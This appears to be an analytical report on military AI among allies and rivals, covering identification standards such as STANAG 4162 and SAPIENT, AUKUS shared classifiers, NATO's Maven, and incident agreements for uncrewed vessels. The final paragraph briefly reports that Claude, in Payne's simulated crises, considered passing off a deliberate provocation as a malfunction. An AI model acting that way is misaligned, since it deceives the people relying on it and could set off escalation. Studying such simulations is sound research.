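6. A loss table assigns a cost to each label for each true identity. The software weights these costs by the probabilities and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss.

| Label | Loss if friend | Loss if enemy (peace) | Loss if enemy (war) | Expected loss (peace) | Expected loss (war) |
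|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Suspect | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Hostile | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The same evidence therefore produces "suspect" under the peacetime table and "hostile" under the wartime one. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, say users need a separate loss table for each combination of circumstances, such as the alert state and the aircraft's position. Two allies could run identical software, exchange every vector and still display different labels because they prepared different tables. But they could at least trace the disagreement to the tables, and would not mistake it for a disagreement about the aircraft.

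The process also warns an operator when sources conflict, for example when one rates a class as very likely and another as very unlikely.

### Sending the label or the evidence

Forces usually exchange only the final label over Link 16. Bodenmüller points out that the receiver then can't judge what the label was based on, which often makes results hard to compare in coalition operations.

Suppose a ship queries an aircraft in the same area and gets no IFF reply. With a prior of 10%, it puts the chance of an enemy at 53%. An allied ship then sends the label "suspect", which might rest on either of two things:

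| Basis for the ally's label | Chance of an enemy, given both ships' evidence |
|---|---|
| A radar signal ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend | 92% |
| The ally's own IFF query, which also got no reply | 68% |

If the receiving ship's decision threshold is 75%, it should engage in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though its screen shows the same message in both. A crew that always treated the label as new evidence would wrongly engage in the second case.

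The second silence adds little evidence of an enemy because one broken transponder would explain both. STANAG 4162 handles this correctly by multiplying the two IFF vectors before it translates them into friend and enemy. A working transponder misses both queries with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, assuming that it misses each one independently. The probability that a friend is silent twice is then 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05, or about 0.052. The second query therefore raises the likelihood ratio only from about 10 to 19, and no number of further silent queries could raise it above 20. If the receiver instead multiplied two IFF results that had already been translated into friend and enemy, it would get a ratio of 105 and a 92% chance of an enemy. Each additional ally that queried a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, like the Tornado, would then increase the estimated probability that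 it was an enemy.

Vectors needn't use much of the data link's capacity, since forces can agree on a list of them in advance and send only a reference. Secrecy is a bigger problem. To use the references, allies need tables that show how often each sensor makes each kind of mistake, and those tables would be very useful to an opponent.

The tables also have to be accurate. Stroscher and Schneider studied how sensitive the process was to imprecise figures and found no problem with known sensors. A learned classifier is harder to describe in a fixed table because its error rates may change with a new camera or new terrain, as the tests on retinal photographs suggested.

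Stroscher and Schneider, who had helped develop the standard, also built a prototype for a German air defence control centre and tested it on simulated and live data. They report operational benefits but no identification rates. The live data differed from what the specifications had led them to expect, so the software needed long periods of tuning. They also note that the standard doesn't cover the steps around the core calculation, including the one that attaches a report to a track. That step went wrong on the Vincennes, when an operator attached a military IFF code to the airliner. Two allies could therefore exchange a correct vector but attach it to different aircraft.

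According to Bodenmüller, several airborne, naval and ground-based systems already used the process by 2018, but the standard had yet to make it possible for them to exchange source data.

### SAPIENT

Newer counter-drone systems use SAPIENT, an open British standard that mainly standardises message formats. The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed it so that customers could mix sensors from different manufacturers. Each sensor analyses its own data and sends short reports to a fusion node, a program that merges them into tracks and can order sensors to look somewhere or change their settings. The UK government's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* explains that the standard defines what components exchange but not how they work internally, which protects manufacturers' algorithms.

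An earlier version of the specification, the UK government's *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, left much open to interpretation. It required a detection report to include a location but made classification optional. A sensor could attach a confidence to every class, to the most likely class only, or to none. If it reported only "military drone, 0.55", the fusion node couldn't determine whether the other 0.45 belonged to "commercial drone" or "bird".

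The document also defined confidence as the probability that an object belongs to a class. Unlike a likelihood vector, that probability already includes a prior, and a recipient could not tell from the message what the prior was.

Systems can use the same word to mean different things. In SAPIENT, "unknown" meant that the sensor was certain the object belonged to none of the listed classes, whereas NATO's identity category "unknown" covers an object that a force has evaluated but can't identify. SAPIENT's list distinguished military from commercial drones but had no entries for friend or hostile, so each user had to add that judgement. A fusion node could set a sensor's detection threshold to "low", "medium" or "high", but the document attached no numbers to these words, so one radar set to "medium" might detect a drone that another radar on the same setting would miss.

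The British Standards Institution publishes the current form of the standard as BSI Flex 335. Its second version lets users define their own list of classes while the system is running, which according to the UK government makes it usable for anything from underwater sensors to space. Two allies can therefore both comply with the standard while using different lists.

### NATO's counter-drone exercises

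NATO has tested the SAPIENT standard at its Technical Interoperability Exercises (TIE) in the Netherlands. In November 2021 it supported more than 70 connections between counter-drone equipment and command systems, according to the UK government's *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems*. It linked 17 sensor modules to seven decision modules, and some of them worked together without any integration work. *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (sUAS News, 2026) reports 31 sensor modules and 13 decision modules at a later exercise.

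These are good results for connection and message format. The 2023 exercise brought together about 70 systems from nearly 60 companies. Shephard Media's *NATO reveals details of C-UAS exercise* reports that it focused on whether the systems could connect, communicate and operate with one another. Participants reported tracks, alerts and images. Some systems could aim weapons automatically, but nobody fired a weapon during the exercise.

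A company can certify its own compliance with the standard, and Dstl provides free software for checking messages. Such a check can't establish whether a message is true, so a sensor that misidentified every bird as a military drone could still pass.

*Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), from NATO's communications agency (NCIA), reports that the 2026 exercise included more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command applications from 11 member states, Ukraine and Australia. The agency assessed how stable the tracks were, how well systems identified drones, and how well the whole chain from detection to engagement worked against realistic threats.

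TIE26 also included a contest in which four teams faced the same drone attack, according to *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026), a press release from one of the companies, carried by Autonomy Global. Airwayz's software led a team with equipment from 13 countries and was one of only a handful of command systems to send orders directly to weapons and jammers. This is the closest any public trial has come to giving different allied systems the same attack and observing their responses. However, the company's certificate covers connections to 31 fusion nodes and 15 sensors or weapons, and the press release doesn't compare the four teams' labels or responses.

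Soldiers then used the best performers in the field at Exercise Baltic Trust in Latvia in August. NCIA (2026) measured detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy. The exercise series' director, US Navy Captain Joe Pisoni, called technical interoperability "only the starting point".

Dutch forces also used SAPIENT-compliant systems to intercept numerous unauthorised drones during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, according to the UK government's *Security breach averted*. This is better evidence of SAPIENT's usefulness than an exercise, but only one country's forces were in charge, so it shows little about how two national commands would have reacted to the same drone.

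Savage reported in *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* (2023) that SAPIENT, a counter-drone standard, would become a NATO standardisation agreement once 14 countries approved it. It has instead become the basis of STANREC 4869, a recommendation that members are free to ignore.

### Shared algorithms in AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone beyond common messages and shared classifiers under AUKUS, their security partnership. At the first trial, in England in April 2023, they ran jointly developed models on one another's drones, swapped models between aircraft and retrained them in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

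A later trial took place at Project Convergence, a large American-led experiment. Aircraft from the three countries flew together while a team on the ground worked on models that picked targets for simulated strikes (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* reports that an "AI officer" checked a detection before authorising an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike.

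Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States each used to train separate models on their own data and run them on their own platforms, according to Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. The three can now combine any of their datasets, models and platforms. This removes one cause of divergence, since two forces that run the same model on the same data should extract the same evidence from it. It does not prevent errors that every copy of a model shares. Retraining in flight could also bring the divergence back, because two drones that take off with identical models might learn from different views of the battlefield and land with different models.

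The partners now regularly use the idea to hunt submarines. All three fly the P-8 patrol aircraft, which drops listening buoys into the sea, and a joint algorithm lets each process the others' buoy data. Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024) notes that such data are highly sensitive even among close allies because they reveal what each country is tracking and where. At the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, the teams tested new versions of these algorithms against each other in live conditions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Nobody has published a record of the sounds on which the versions disagreed, though it would be useful evidence.

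The Australian Department of Defence reports that in March 2026 the AUKUS partners exchanged mission and sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026) lists their plans for the rest of the year, including common command software for uncrewed vessels, a common baseline for autonomy and a shared environment for simulated tests. The test environment would be a good place to compare the systems' responses. But these three countries already share a lot of intelligence, so their success is weak evidence that all of NATO could do the same.

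### Measuring responses

The largest interoperability exercise involved 40 nations, 573 systems and more than 25,000 tests in June 2025, according to Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025). But 573 systems form about 164,000 pairs, so the tests could have covered only around 15% of them even if no pair was tested twice. Many of those pairs will never need to communicate. The more serious limit is that a successful exchange of data doesn't show that two systems would respond alike.

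A trial to compare responses would feed the same recorded attack to several national systems and log each one's evidence, label, recommendation and final action. If two systems responded differently to one track in 200, a trial with 100 tracks would have only a 39% chance of revealing a difference. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 tracks. The organisers would also have to ask each crew what it thought its ally's response meant, because the crews' actions, whether matching or different, wouldn't show if they had understood each other.

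The public results of allied trials show that machines from many countries can connect and exchange tracks quickly, but the results give almost no information on whether those machines would act alike under attack.

### Coalition decision support and NATO's Maven

Decision support systems promise help at a higher level, by giving commanders from different countries the same information. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn studied this for CSET in September 2026, using the American Maven Smart System as their main example. They examined four uses:

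- Maven can build a common picture of where forces are and what they are doing.
- It can support decisions about targets, including by keeping track of the national caveats that coalitions now store in "enormous spreadsheets".
- It can speed up foreign disclosure, the process by which officials decide what an ally may see.
- It can translate between languages, a barrier that has contributed to near-fatal incidents.

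All four uses could reduce miscommunication between allies. For example, a battery commander who could see which aircraft were due home would have less need to guess from their flight paths. The study finds advantages in each use, but it assesses their potential and doesn't measure how many misunderstandings the software prevents.

NATO adopted its own version of Maven unusually fast. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the alliance's operational headquarters chose the system in spring 2025, amid disputes over tariffs and Ukraine. CSET found that it gained initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, although accreditation can take 18 months on American networks. It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System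 Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

Accreditation tests whether a system is secure enough to handle classified data, but not whether two headquarters would get the same advice. NATO's Maven can run any AI model, including ones from France's Mistral and America's Meta, so two staffs looking at the same map could receive different recommendations. During NATO's exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026, planners used the system to automate scripts and the opposing side's responses. This was a useful trial of the software, but it didn't test whether allied staffs would receive consistent recommendations.

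### Behavioural standards

CNAS argues that autonomous systems need standards for behaviour, because existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate. Machines would need an equivalent of the procedures human crews learn, such as rules that automatically keep one system out of the way of another's fire.

Such a standard would have to cover cases like that of the two loitering munitions that classified a tank differently. If each munition can give a target any of NATO's six identity categories, there are 21 possible combinations of labels, and the labels differ in 15 of them. A standard could specify a response to each combination, such as "if one reports friend and the other hostile, both break off". With three munitions there are 56 combinations, so engineers would probably write a general rule rather than a list. They would still have to decide how much weight to give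 each munition's confidence and what to do if the link fails.

CNAS also wants testing authorities to certify that systems are sufficiently interoperable, and wants developers to use common simulation tools. If every team tests its drones in the same simulated environment, the drones may behave compatibly without the teams having to negotiate every detail.

These proposals concern the American armed services, which answer to one defence secretary. Allies would find them harder to adopt because they answer to separate governments and have conflicting rules on who may authorise a strike. An enemy that knows the procedure can also exploit it. If both munitions always break off when one identifies the target as friendly, an enemy crew needs to fool only one of them.

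### Secrecy, vendors and sovereign AI

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) described early the main obstacles to allies using AI together: some allies would have AI and others wouldn't, governments would hesitate to share the sensitive data it needs, and rivals could use deception to disrupt coordination. The paper proposed international agreements and standards as the remedy.

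NATO officials now tend to blame policy more than technology. Tom Goffus, who runs the alliance's operations division, said in November 2025 that members already had enough sensors to track many air threats, but that the data was held in incompatible systems. Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) quotes him as adding, "This is not a technical problem." Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, similarly argued in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) that progress depends mainly on governance.

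In November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, reportedly said that outdated security policies limited allies' ability to share classified information. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the remark from the publication Rapporteur in *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). Sputnik has an interest in highlighting NATO's difficulties, but the remark fits what Goffus and Lynch said.

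Several remedies would not require allies to reveal their secrets. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, wants governments to recognise one another's security approvals, so that a company doesn't have to repeat the process in each country. Its members would save money, but the delay it describes also affects armed forces. Software could also help disclosure officers apply complicated guidance faster. Allies can often share a likelihood vector or a model when they would refuse to share the sensor recording behind it, though a determined partner could learn something about the sensor from the vector or the model.

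Open standards are the usual way to make proprietary software work together. According to sUAS News, more than 50 companies are developing products for SAPIENT, partly because it doesn't require them to reveal their algorithms. The standard lets machines connect without showing how they produce their scores. A buyer could partly make up for this by requiring manufacturers to disclose measured error rates while letting them keep the code secret.

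Dependence on American companies is a more political problem. CSET reports a backlash in allied countries against deals with Palantir, which supplies Maven, and says the US government's recent actions against the AI company Anthropic have added to doubts about American suppliers. AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes Patrick Justel asking whether to adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven programme, replied that there was "nothing negative about it" and that 15 systems had joined in under a year. His reply was about performance, but the critics are asking what would happen if Washington withdrew its support.

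Being able to run a French model on Maven gives European allies only partial independence, because the platform is still American. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European members must be able to use military AI without the United States, including the advanced models needed to coordinate operations. Such "sovereign AI" could divide the alliance again if each country built its own. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) finds little consensus within NATO on what makes a cloud service sovereign. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* sees the greatest danger in NATO and the European Union diverging without managing the consequences.

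Allies can use separate national systems without making miscommunication worse. Separately developed classifiers are less likely to make the same errors, so a disagreement between them can be a useful warning if the allies can also see the evidence behind each classification. Governments could keep their own models and still require each one to produce evidence in a common form. Writing this requirement into contracts now would be much easier than adding it after each country has bought its own system.

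## Agreements between rivals on encounters and military AI

Rivals won't share classifiers or full rules of engagement, because an enemy could exploit both. But they can share things the other side will see or hear anyway, such as how close their ships may come, which signals they use, when they plan to hold exercises and whom to call after an accident. They can also define their terms. Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures.

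Agreements to prevent accidental war became prominent during the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they might one day fight, but neither wanted a war to start by mistake, so in June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders.

### Rules for meeting at sea and in the air

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires a ship watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but sets no minimum distance. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship or shine searchlights at its bridge, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping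 or aircraft. The two navies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss incidents.

The agreement bans actions that look like the start of an attack, without requiring either side to reveal when it would fire. A crew that sees none of these actions has less reason to fear an attack.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea brought similar rules to the Pacific in April 2014, when about twenty navies adopted it, including those of China, Japan and the United States. The voluntary code gives ships a short list of standard radio phrases and signals, and advises commanders not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at the ships and aircraft they meet.

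That advice is relevant to the radar dispute near Okinawa in December 2025, when China described the J-15s' signal as search radar, in effect denying that its pilots had done what the code warns against. A rule about fire-control radar works only if both sides agree on which signals it covers, and many modern fighters use one radar both to search and to guide missiles.

The United States and China also have two bilateral arrangements. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for regular talks between their armed forces. A memorandum of November 2014 contains rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and the two governments added an annex on aircraft in 2015. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), officers from both sides met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed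 how they had carried out the memorandum that year. The notice does not give the number of incidents or mention uncrewed vessels.

The 1972 text covers only manned aircraft and defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, so an armed uncrewed boat would arguably fall outside it.

### Whether the rules reduced incidents

American naval officers have generally credited the 1972 agreement with making encounters safer. *AI and International Stability*, a CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, refers more cautiously to its "perceived success".

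The record between the United States and China looks worse. The memorandum had been in force since 2014, but in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had documented more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after the two presidents met that November. The written rules had not changed, so political relations probably explain much of the rise and fall.

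Incident counts like these can't show what an agreement caused. Suppose two navies have 100 incidents in 1,000 encounters in the year before an agreement, and 60 in 400 encounters in the year after. The count fell by 40%, but only because the navies met less often. The share of encounters that led to an incident rose from 10% to 15%.

The timing of these agreements also makes their effect hard to judge. The 1972 agreement coincided with the first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles, when relations were improving anyway. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after an unusually bad period, which might have ended without one. In addition, regular meetings for raising complaints give navies a reason to record more incidents than before.

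An agreement may also limit the damage from clashes without making them rarer. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrict the use of firearms near their disputed border. CNAS notes that the restrictions did not prevent the fighting in the Himalayas in 2020 but probably reduced deaths, because both sides generally avoided using guns.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They offer it as an idea for discussion. It relies on the fact that a rival can see whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance, even though it can't see the code inside.

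Besides rules of behaviour, the agreement could include advance information about deployments in disputed areas, talks between the two militaries, and perhaps a hotline for incidents in progress. It need not be legally binding, but the parties should write it down so that each knows what to expect.

They draw a second model from maritime prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onwards. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so prize law set out which ships they could attack, what markings they had to carry and how they should treat captured crews. An uncrewed boat that has lost its radio link is in a similar position because it has to act on earlier instructions.

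Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the side that broke it. An army that refuses to accept surrender, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Prize law did not work this way for submarines, which exposed themselves to attack when they surfaced to comply, and in the First World War the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that made stealthy underwater drones broadcast their positions would probably fail for the same reason.

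A state could also announce on its own that its uncrewed vessels will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state did so, and every system worked, nobody would start shooting. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing which side of the road you will drive on, which works as long as both drivers mainly want to avoid a crash. The policy also depends on correct classification, because two boats that shoot only in reply can still end up fighting if one mistakes a signal flare for gunfire.

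### Two uncrewed vessels

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each send an armed uncrewed patrol boat into waters that both claim. The boats detect each other at night from 10 kilometres away.

| What happens | How the other side misreads it | Measure that could prevent the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| B's boat turns towards A's to avoid a fishing boat | A's software takes the turn for an attack run | A minimum distance, so that a turn outside it is no cause for alarm |
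| B's boat switches on its navigation radar | A's classifier labels it fire-control radar | An agreed list of signals that neither side will use in an encounter |
| B's boat does not answer the radio | A takes silence as a sign of hostility | Standard signals that software can send and answer |
| A's boat fires a warning shot because of a fault | B's government thinks A's leaders ordered it | A hotline |
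| B sends six more boats the next morning for a planned exercise | A takes them for retaliation | Advance notification |

Keeping autonomous boats out of the area would prevent the encounter. CNAS lists this option too, but warns that agreement is hardest to reach where escalation is most likely. A government may fear that keeping its boats away would weaken its claim to the water.

The measures also work at different speeds. If each boat travels at 30 knots, they will cover the 10 kilometres between them in a little over five minutes. Officials could hardly find out over a hotline in that time why B's boat had turned. The engineers therefore have to program the distances and signals in advance, and the hotline is mainly useful in the hours after the encounter.

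Rules can also make a rare fault more dangerous. In the lock-on model, if a ban cut harmless lock-ons from 15% to 1% of encounters, the chance that any given lock-on meant an attack would rise from 24% to 83%. A fires when that chance is above 50%, so it would hold its fire before the ban but fire at every lock-on afterward, including a harmless one in about 1 of every 100 encounters. Most of its targets would be real attackers, but B would still want a very fast way to report that a radar had malfunctioned.

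Marking the boats might help. Horowitz and Scharre suggest paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous a system is. They compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the other pilot can see the missiles, whereas B could put a light meaning "autonomous" on a boat that a human was steering and later blame the software for an attack. "Autonomous" is also vague, since a boat might navigate by itself but need permission to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre think that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. A would learn less from a narrower mark meaning "nobody on board", but could sometimes check it with a camera.

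UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, has started by classifying the risks of military AI. *AI and International Security*, by Puscas, sorts them into two groups and leaves specific confidence-building measures to a later phase of the project. The first group comes from the technology and consists of systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, cyberattacks on them, and operators who trust them too much or too little. The second concerns relations between states and consists of miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Puscas stresses that risks in the first group can lead to those in the second, as when a malfunction causes a state to miscalculate.

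In the encounter between A and B, the false radar label is a technical failure that leads to A's miscalculation that B is about to attack. An agreed list of signals helps only if the classifier recognises them, so better testing would address the problem earlier. CNAS proposes that states publish how they test military AI without revealing technical details, but this might help a rival build more reliable weapons.

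### A common vocabulary

Puscas considers a shared lexicon of risks one of the first things states need. In October 2026, Warner and Romansky made a similar case in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, calling for a common way to talk about military AI across armed services, agencies and countries. According to the Australian air force's summary, they see missing definitions and unreliable data as a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons. They propose common databases as part of the solution.

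It is hard to test whether vocabulary is the bigger obstacle, since states that understand each other perfectly may still refuse to be bound by an agreement. But vocabulary does cause confusion. In UN discussions on military AI, panellists listed terms that different groups use in different senses, including "reliability", "autonomy" and "meaningful human control".

The American and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. In September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting what the White House called "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and what China's State Council called "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted sentence defines an incident. The article explains that both terms mean artificial intelligence, but "superintelligence" normally refers to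 systems far more capable than people, which would not include a patrol boat's classifier.

Rivals may be able to understand each other without a shared dictionary. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the experts decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each side would know exactly what the other meant. This is less ambitious than a common standard and probably more useful between rivals. An American official reading a Chinese statement about "human control" needs to know what Beijing means by the term, but does not need Beijing to adopt the American meaning. UNIDIR and its partners discussed these talks as an example of confidence-building at a 2026 summit on military AI (UNIDIR, 2026).

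Agreed wording can also hide disagreement from a rival that reads only the text. In late 2025, the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed to describe them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention (*Rolling text*, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (UN transcript, 2026). Another UN transcript shows that Turkey then put on record its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

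### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

#### Principles for military AI

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on states to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

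A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". REAIM (2026) also recognises a need for better shared understanding of the risks.

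The Spanish foreign ministry's list of signatories to REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan but none of the other six nuclear-armed states. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, doubts whether there will be a fourth summit. Signatories can still use the principles among themselves, but the declaration doesn't help when American and Chinese boats meet, because neither country signed it.

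#### Autonomous weapons at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus and so gives each of its 128 members a veto. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva three weeks later, the majority could not prevail.

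Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty and criticises the result, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft's wording changed through the final night. Most states began the week wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. They repeatedly weakened the draft to win over Russia and the United States, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

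The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

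Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The group's previous mandate, which CCW (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group may now work on the instrument itself. This is very little progress for a convention that has spent a decade on the subject.

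Even a strong treaty would cover only part of the problem, because it would regulate which weapons states may use and how, but not the signals two boats exchange when they meet. An unarmed surveillance boat, or an armed one whose operator approves each shot, might fall outside the treaty and still set off a crisis by turning the wrong way.

#### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have made faster progress on communication channels than on rules. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced the incident channel and a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November. China's foreign ministry said they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The Chinese notice of the Shanghai talks in November does not mention the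 memorandum.

Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that on 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This is a remark by one side's finance minister, not a published agreement. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

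The headline of that article describes the understanding as covering "major military strikes", which is much narrower than "any military decisions". The broad version might require the United States to give up the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless switching them on counts as human involvement, while the narrow version would require almost no change. Until someone writes the understanding down, a Chinese officer who sees an American ship fire automatically can't tell whether the United States has violated it.

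#### Human control over nuclear weapons

Pledges about nuclear weapons are clearer. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the same principle.

Trump, Xi and Putin had a chance to extend it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. It also sets no date for the dialogue, as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) points out.

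Horowitz and Scharre explain that this pledge is relatively easy to make because a state would normally sign only if it already wanted humans to decide, so it loses little if a rival cheats. The exception is a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders. It might want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one. With such a system, the state could feel safer and might be less tempted to launch on an uncertain warning.

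The pledge covers only the decision to launch, and a president may base that decision on a warning that AI has classified and options that a language model has drafted. Two states could both keep the pledge and still respond differently to the same radar signal.

### Objections to sharing limits

Opponents of these measures worry that a rival will exploit any limit it knows about. If A announces that its boats fire only when fired upon, B can block them, ram them or tow them away. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines without firing a shot and kept it for five days. The danger is greatest with declarations about when a system will shoot. A minimum-distance rule lets B predict where A's boat will be, but not what would make it fire. An agreement could also ban towing and seizure.

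Inspection is a harder problem. Just Security notes that policy alone can determine how autonomously a weapon operates, so an inspector who read all its code would learn what it can do but not which mode a commander will choose.

Rules about visible behaviour avoid part of this difficulty, because each encounter is a test of compliance. If B's boats broke the distance rule in one encounter in 20, A would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach in 59 encounters. But a software update could suddenly change the boats' behaviour, and A would have to start counting again. Good behaviour in peacetime also does not prove much about how the boats would behave in a crisis.

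Some governments value ambiguity because a rival that doesn't know what will trigger a response may keep further away. Clear rules would remove that caution. But while uncertainty about a government's willingness to fight may deter a rival, a rival that can't tell whether a shot was ordered or caused by a fault doesn't know how to adjust its behaviour, and may decide to shoot first. A government can keep its firing threshold secret and still publish the distances its boats will keep, answer the hotline and announce its exercises.

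A government may still want to keep both kinds of uncertainty, because they let it pass off a deliberate provocation as a malfunction, as Claude considered doing in one of Payne's simulated crises. It could sign an agreement and then not answer the hotline. Its silence would be some evidence that it meant to fire, though a government might also say nothing because it did not yet know why its boat had fired.
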